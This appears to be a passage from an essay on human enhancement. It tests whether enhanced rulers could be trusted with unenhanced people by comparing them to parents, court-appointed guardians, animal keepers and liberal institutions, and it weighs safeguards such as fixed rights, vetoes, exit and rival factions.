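Parents decide what small children eat, where they live and whom they meet, and most use this power for the children's good. US child-protection agencies identified about 546,000 victims of abuse or neglect in 2023, or roughly 7 in every 1,000 children. Surveys find far more victims. David Finkelhor and colleagues surveyed 4,000 American families in 2014 and found that a minority of the children, about 15 per cent, had suffered some maltreatment by a caregiver in the past year, including emotional abuse.

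Kinship explains some of this care, because parents who neglected their children would leave fewer descendants. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson found that Canadian stepfathers beat young children to death at more than 100 times the rate of genetic fathers. Such killings were rare, though, and researchers have disputed whether the pattern holds in Sweden. But parents can care just as much for unrelated children. Laura Hamilton and colleagues (2007) compared about 13,000 American families and found that adoptive couples gave their children at least as much time and money as genetic parents did. In *The Case for Enhancing People*, the science writer Ronald Bailey (2011) recalls that many bioethicists expected in vitro fertilisation to weaken parental love, and cites a study in which families who used it were as well adjusted as others.

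Adoption gives some hope that unrelated guardians would rule well. However, agencies screen adopters, who have often waited years for a child. There may be nobody able to screen enhanced rulers, and some of those rulers would rather have the land to themselves.

Affection also grows with daily contact. A father with two children hears most of their complaints. A guardian with a million subjects would know most of them only through statistics, unless enhancement let her attend to them all and she wanted to.

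Affection protects children less well when their parents gain by favouring some over others. In 1990 Amartya Sen estimated that more than 100 million women were missing from the world's population, largely because girls in parts of Asia and north Africa got less food and medical care than boys. In much of India and China, sons supported their parents in old age, while daughters joined their husbands' families. The economist Nancy Qian (2008) found that a larger share of girls survived in Chinese counties that grew tea, which women usually picked, after reforms made it more profitable. The share fell where reforms favoured orchards, which mostly employed men. Either daughters had become more valuable to their parents, or mothers who earned more had gained more say at home.

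A child's growing independence gives parents a further reason to treat her well. Within twenty years she will be able to leave, judge how they treated her and decide whether to help them when they are old. The law also reduces parents' control as she grows. In the *Gillick* case of 1985, Britain's highest court held that a child under sixteen can consent to medical treatment once she understands it well enough. The unenhanced might never gain this independence from their rulers. Rulers born enhanced would also have no memory of being unenhanced, whereas every parent was once a child.

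The law also limits what parents can do to their children, though this protection came late. The British Parliament made cruelty to cattle a crime in 1822 but did not pass a general law against cruelty to children until 1889. Today a teacher who sees bruises can call a social worker, who can ask a judge to remove the child. The judge is at least as able as the parents, and the police can enforce her order. Enhanced rulers whom nobody could overrule would lack this check, and most of the other influences that make parents take good care of their children would be weaker for them too.

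### Guardians whom courts appoint

Wikler's analogy relies on a different practice, in which courts appoint guardians for incompetent adults. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Guardianship of Adults* (2025) describes the practice in that state. Anyone interested in an adult's well-being can ask a court to appoint a guardian. The court needs clear and convincing evidence that the adult cannot make personal decisions or meet her own needs, even with technology and help in deciding. It must also find that nothing less restrictive than guardianship would be enough. The guardian may choose where she lives and what medical care she receives, while a separate conservator usually manages her money.

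According to *Guardianships* (2010), a report to the Senate by the US Government Accountability Office, people with guardians typically lose the right to sign contracts, marry, buy or sell a house, make medical decisions and vote. Voting rules differ between states, as the Center for American Progress notes. People who lose the vote also lose their part in choosing the legislators who write guardianship law.

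Minnesota supervises guardians mainly through annual reports that the guardians themselves write on the adult's condition. A neglectful guardian must therefore report the effects of her own neglect, and the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor concluded that the reports were of limited use for monitoring. In a sample of 62 cases, guardians often missed reporting deadlines and faced few consequences. The state did not require guardians to have any training, and its courts relied heavily on outsiders and the people under guardianship to report problems. Some people under guardianship told the auditors that their guardians arranged medical care and spoke up for them, while others said that guardians ignored their wishes or obstructed their treatment.

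GAO selected 20 cases that had ended in a criminal conviction or a finding of liability, and found that the guardians had improperly taken $5.4 million from 158 people. In Missouri, a former taxi driver embezzled more than $640,000 from an 87-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease and spent some of it on a Hummer. County workers found the man living in the guardian's filthy basement, wearing a nappy. In 12 of the 20 cases, the courts had failed to oversee guardians after appointing them. In 6, the courts had not screened guardians properly and had put people with criminal convictions or serious money troubles in charge of large estates.

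GAO's investigators also applied for guardian certification in four states using two invented identities, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number. They met the requirements in all four states, none of which checked the applicants' credit or whether the number was valid.

More recent figures come from Texas, where state auditors read courts' guardianship files. The Texas Office of Court Administration's *Guardianship Abuse, Fraud, and Exploitation Deterrence Program Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* covers 7,590 files, most from 22 counties that had done badly in earlier reviews. Of the 4,669 active cases, 1,569, or about 34 per cent, broke the reporting rules. The auditors also discovered that 474 of the people under guardianship had died. The office's *GAFEDP Annual Report FY 22* covered a broader set of 13,373 cases in 106 counties and also found 34 per cent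 out of compliance.

A missing report does not prove abuse. The auditors recorded nine concerns about people's well-being and no cases of fraud or abuse in the courts they reviewed for the first time in 2025. But a court that does not know whether someone is alive can hardly know whether her guardian treats her well. The auditors also reported that compliance improved by an average of 11 per cent in the weak counties they revisited. The checks probably helped, although counties chosen for unusually poor results would tend to do somewhat better the next time anyway.

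### Why nobody knows how common abuse is

*Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023) gives 1.3 million as the best estimate of the number of adult guardianship cases in the United States. The researchers interviewed and surveyed experts in state court offices, none of whom could collect figures on how often abuse by guardians was confirmed. Experts from at least 14 states could readily say how many guardianships their courts were responsible for, but those from the other states could not. Most states had no formal way to complain about a guardian. Courts seldom counted the complaints people did make, and much of the evidence remained in files that someone would have to read one by one. GAO's *Elder Abuse* (2016) had also concluded that the national extent of abuse by guardians was unknown.

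Even a perfect count of proven cases would not give the rate of abuse. If guardians are abusive in 1 per cent of 1.3 million cases, courts that catch a tenth of them will record 1,300. If guardians are abusive in 10 per cent, courts that catch only a hundredth of them will also record 1,300. To tell these situations apart, someone would have to visit a random sample of people under guardianship and find out how they were living. GAO's 20 cases cannot show the rate, because GAO selected cases in which a court or agency had already established wrongdoing. GAO also said that many guardians serve the people in their charge well.

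Court-appointed guardians may also be no worse than the alternatives. Teaster and colleagues reviewed press reports and found that financial exploitation more often involved people who misused a power of attorney, usually relatives or carers, than guardians.

These findings weaken Wikler's analogy, although they don't show that most guardians are selfish. He treats the humane guardian as a familiar model for enhanced rulers to imitate, but nobody has measured how many guardians are humane. Some also rob the people in their care, even though judges can remove them and prosecutors can send them to prison.

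### Help with deciding

Wikler's argument starts from the claim that societies are sometimes right to take decisions away from incompetent adults. The United Nations committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities disagrees. Article 12 of the convention, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. It requires governments to give disabled people any support they need to use that capacity, with safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence. In 2014 the committee said that governments must replace guardianship with such support.

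Under supported decision-making, an adult chooses people she trusts to help her decide, but makes the decision herself. A man with an intellectual disability might ask his sister to explain a lease in plain words and go with him to see the flat. He can then sign it even if she would have chosen a different flat. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *2025-2026 Right to Counsel in Guardianship Cases Overview* counts 39 American states that formally recognise such agreements, although the United States has never ratified the convention. Peru went further in 2018 and largely abolished guardianship for disabled adults.

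Many governments think the committee goes too far, and Canada and Australia reserved the right to keep some forms of guardianship. Their position is easiest to defend when someone cannot express any wish. The committee says that others should then act on the best interpretation of what that person would want, instead of on their own view of her interests. This changes the standard for the decision, but someone else still makes it.

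For people who can express a choice, support in making decisions is a middle way between Wikler's guardians and Gentzel's insistence on leaving competent adults alone. An unenhanced woman in an enhanced city could have an adviser who explained contracts and warned her about dangerous medicines. She would make the final decisions and could replace an adviser she distrusted. This would address much of Wikler's worry that she might harm herself.

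Her adviser could still rule her in practice. A far more intelligent adviser might get her to agree to almost anything by choosing which facts to mention and in what order, and leave her believing it was her own idea. A brother who helps with a lease can do this too, but his neighbours may notice. Two advisers who did not know each other would give her some protection, especially if each gained by exposing the other's tricks.

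### Pets, farmed animals and wildlife

Animals are the only beings that humans rule across a wide gap between species. Humans are cleverer than dogs, pigs and gorillas, but treat the three very differently.

Among animals, pets come closest to having caring guardians. Americans spent about $152 billion on their pets in 2024, according to the American Pet Products Association, and many owners pay for surgery that costs far more than a new animal. But this kindness depends on somebody wanting the animal. American shelters took in about 5.8 million dogs and cats in 2024 and killed about 600,000. Affection can also harm animals. Breeders gave French bulldogs the flat faces that buyers find charming, and many of the dogs struggle to breathe. In a 2024 study of more than 580,000 British dogs, Kirsten McMillan and colleagues found that French bulldogs had a median lifespan of 9.8 years, compared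 with 12.5 for dogs as a whole.

Farmers feed and shelter far more animals than pet owners do, but for their own profit. The world's farmers raise and slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. Breeders have made meat chickens grow much faster. When Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised an old and a modern strain on the same feed, the old strain weighed 0.9 kilograms at eight weeks and the modern one 4.2 kilograms. Many fast-growing birds go lame under their own weight. Hatcheries also kill billions of male chicks from egg-laying breeds a year because they lay no eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat.

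Olson compared his stationary bandit to a rancher who protects his cattle, but an owner's stake in total output does not always protect each animal. Suppose a shed holds 1,000 hens that lay 300 eggs a year each. If the farmer crowds in 1,400, each lays only 250, but the total rises from 300,000 to 350,000. He will crowd them if the extra eggs bring in more than the extra hens cost, even though every hen is worse off. A selfish ruler could make the same calculation about housing his workers.

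Intelligence does not explain why people pamper dogs and eat pigs, since pigs are probably about as clever. In 2024 South Korea passed a law that will ban the slaughter of dogs for meat from 2027, but it does not cover pigs. By then, more Koreans kept dogs as pets and fewer ate them.

People protect some wild animals without trying to run their lives. In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams wondered whether someone who wanted to reduce all suffering should also stop animals from hurting one another, and he thought there was something crazy about the idea. Conservationists mostly protect habitats and keep hunters out, and this can work well. There are now more than 1,000 mountain gorillas, up from perhaps 620 in 1989, and vets even treat some for injuries. The gorillas benefit because people find them moving and tourists pay $1,500 each to spend an hour with them in Rwanda.

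Conservation usually aims to save a species, which may require killing individual animals. In 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over thirty years to save the rarer spotted owl. An enhanced ruler who valued humanity as a species might be content to keep a few thousand healthy people. Most wild animals have no such protectors and live where people want to farm or build. By weight, wild mammals make up about 4 per cent of all mammals, livestock about 60 per cent and humans 36 per cent, according to a 2018 estimate by Yinon Bar-On and colleagues.

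This suggests that the size of the gap would be a poor guide to how enhanced rulers would behave. It would matter much more whether they were fond of the unenhanced, profited from them or wanted their land. Since greatly enhanced rulers might have little use for unenhanced workers, wildlife may be a closer comparison than livestock.

### Where the comparison with animals fails

Williams thought humans would always be the trustees of other animals, because animals can neither ask for a justification nor understand one. Oppressed groups of people, by contrast, come of age when they speak for themselves instead of relying on sympathetic members of the group that oppresses them. The unenhanced could speak for themselves from the start. Unlike hens, they could tell their rulers that a new town was making them miserable, explain why, and remember what the rulers had promised.

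The enhanced would also find it harder to think of the unenhanced as a different sort of being. The two groups would share languages, laws and, at first, grandparents. An enhanced judge who read an unenhanced woman's letter would find hopes and arguments much like her own, though simpler.

Being able to speak helps people only if someone listens. Enslaved people could explain exactly what was wrong with slavery, and most owners ignored them. If the gap between rulers and the unenhanced became very wide, the rulers might also come to treat the arguments of the unenhanced as parents treat a child's objections to bedtime, understanding every word without thinking that the decision depended on them.

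The comparison with animals may also understate how much the unenhanced could lose. A well-fed dog with a kind owner probably does not mind having no say in where the family lives, but a person in the same position might mind a great deal and fear what would happen when the owner died.

### Liberal institutions

Bailey is confident that liberal institutions could protect the unenhanced. He points out that slavery, tyranny and aristocracy were common when everyone was unenhanced, and that political ideals, not human biology, have changed over the past two centuries. He argues that as these institutions spread, they increasingly stopped groups with better technology from wiping out weaker ones, and he sees no reason in principle why this should not continue. He also expects people to check one another's reputations so easily that behaving virtuously will be the simplest way to appear virtuous.

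Bailey is right that equal rights have never required equal ability. But the institutions he admires developed among people with broadly similar minds, like Elouise Cobell and the officials she sued. A reputation is also useful only to people who can tell whether someone is behaving well or just appearing to. Bailey may be right that liberal institutions could in principle restrain the enhanced, but this does not show that they would.

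Bognar discusses a much less hopeful prediction. Some egalitarians judge a society by whether its members can deal with one another as equals. They can argue that differences in ability would lead to lasting differences in wealth and power, until one group dominated the other. A liberal state would find this hard to prevent. If it restricted enhancement, it would take sides between citizens' ideas of how to live, but if it left the choice to them, equality might disappear.

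Bognar adds that the unenhanced might instead dominate the enhanced. Politicians could win power by exploiting unenhanced people's distrust of elites, then oppress the enhanced. This is plausible while the unenhanced are numerous, the gap between the groups is moderate and officials count votes honestly. The risk also gives the enhanced a reason to want checks that protect both groups, at least until they are sure of winning.

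### Fixed rights, vetoes and exit

A constitution could guarantee the unenhanced certain rights however far behind they fell. A clever ruler would look for loopholes, so the most useful rights would be those whose violation anyone could see. An unenhanced farmer could see soldiers on his land even if he couldn't tell whether he had been paid a fair price. A rule against officials entering a territory is therefore safer than one requiring them to act in its residents' best interests.

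Rulers might also persuade people to give up their rights. Many legal systems refuse to enforce some agreements for this reason, and John Stuart Mill thought nobody should be free to sell himself into slavery. The unenhanced might also need some rights that they could not sign away, though such rights would restrict their freedom for their own good and would still need someone to enforce them.

Vetoing proposals would be less demanding for the unenhanced than governing, because they would only have to decide whether each proposal was better than the status quo. But whoever writes the proposals has an advantage, as Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in a 1978 model. Suppose the unenhanced would like the enhanced to use 30 per cent of a territory, because the hospitals and factories there serve everyone, and they dislike a shortfall as much as an equal excess. The enhanced now use 10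 per cent and want all of it. If they make a single offer, they can get approval for nearly 50 per cent, because that is slightly closer to 30 than 10 is. If they first close every hospital and factory, so that their use falls to zero, they can get approval for nearly 60.

The veto still does some good, since without it the enhanced would take everything. It would do more if the unenhanced could make their own proposals and the enhanced could not worsen conditions while waiting for an answer. It would protect the unenhanced very little against rulers who could predict and shape each person's vote.

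Unenhanced people would not need to outwit anyone to leave. Bailey gives the example of the Amish, who decide together which technologies to accept and can leave their communities. Bognar mentions that conflict between the enhanced and the unenhanced might end in separate territories. An unenhanced society with its own land could stay simple enough for its members to manage.

The Amish can live as they do partly because American courts protect them, and people who leave need somewhere to go. India forbids outsiders to approach North Sentinel Island, whose few inhabitants hunt and fish and want no visitors. They could not defend the island against the Indian navy, and they keep it because the government chooses to leave them alone. North Sentinel has no harbour that anyone wants, but Great Nicobar, home to another isolated people, the Shompen, lies near one of the world's busiest shipping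 routes. In 2022 the same government approved a port, airport and town there at a cost of about $9 billion. Officials say the Shompen will come to no harm, while critics fear disease and the loss of their forest.

### Rivals, allies and wide access

Disagreement among enhanced people could protect the unenhanced better than any document. Suppose one enhanced party holds 45 per cent of the seats in a legislature, its rival 40 and the unenhanced 15. Either party can win a majority with the help of the unenhanced, so both have a reason to offer them something. If the larger party gains another 6 per cent, it no longer needs them. Evidence on voting, including from Brazil, suggests that voting power can improve people's lives even when their rulers are better educated.

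Rivals can also expose each other's lies. A juror who cannot design an aircraft may still understand an expert who points to a cracked bolt that the other side's expert did not mention. This lets less able people judge some disputes between more able ones, but only while the experts remain opponents. The enhanced might make and keep agreements more easily than we do, and might agree to divide the land of the unenhanced instead of competing for their support.

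Allies among the enhanced would help even if the unenhanced had nothing to offer in return. Animals have benefited from human allies of this kind. In 2018 about 63 per cent of California's voters supported a law against selling eggs, pork and veal from tightly confined animals, although it was likely to raise food prices. But allies choose whom to help, and people have found it easier to raise money for pandas than for frogs. Likewise, the unenhanced might get most help with the problems that moved enhanced people.

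An ally with a professional duty to one client would be more dependable. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel wants every adult who faces guardianship without a lawyer to have one, whether or not they can pay. Enhanced lawyers could represent the unenhanced in the same way and match the ability of the officials they opposed. Whoever paid or disciplined the lawyers could weaken them, so the unenhanced would need to control a secure fund for paying them. The unenhanced would also need enhanced judges willing to rule against other enhanced beings.

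Wide access to enhancement would narrow the gap in ability and so reduce the need for other checks. Bailey expects enhancements to become so cheap and routine that everyone who wants them can have them. But falling prices would not close the gap if new enhancements kept arriving. Suppose that each new enhancement doubles people's ability and takes ten years to reach the poor. The rich will be about twice as able as the poor if one appears every ten years, and 32 times as able if one appears every two years, even though every enhancement eventually reaches everyone.

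Even with equal access, a gap between enhanced and unenhanced people would remain if many refused enhancement, as in Bognar's example. A state could close the gap by making enhancement compulsory, and Bailey worries that a democratic majority might be tempted to do so. This would protect the refusers from enhanced rulers, but only by overruling them for their own good.
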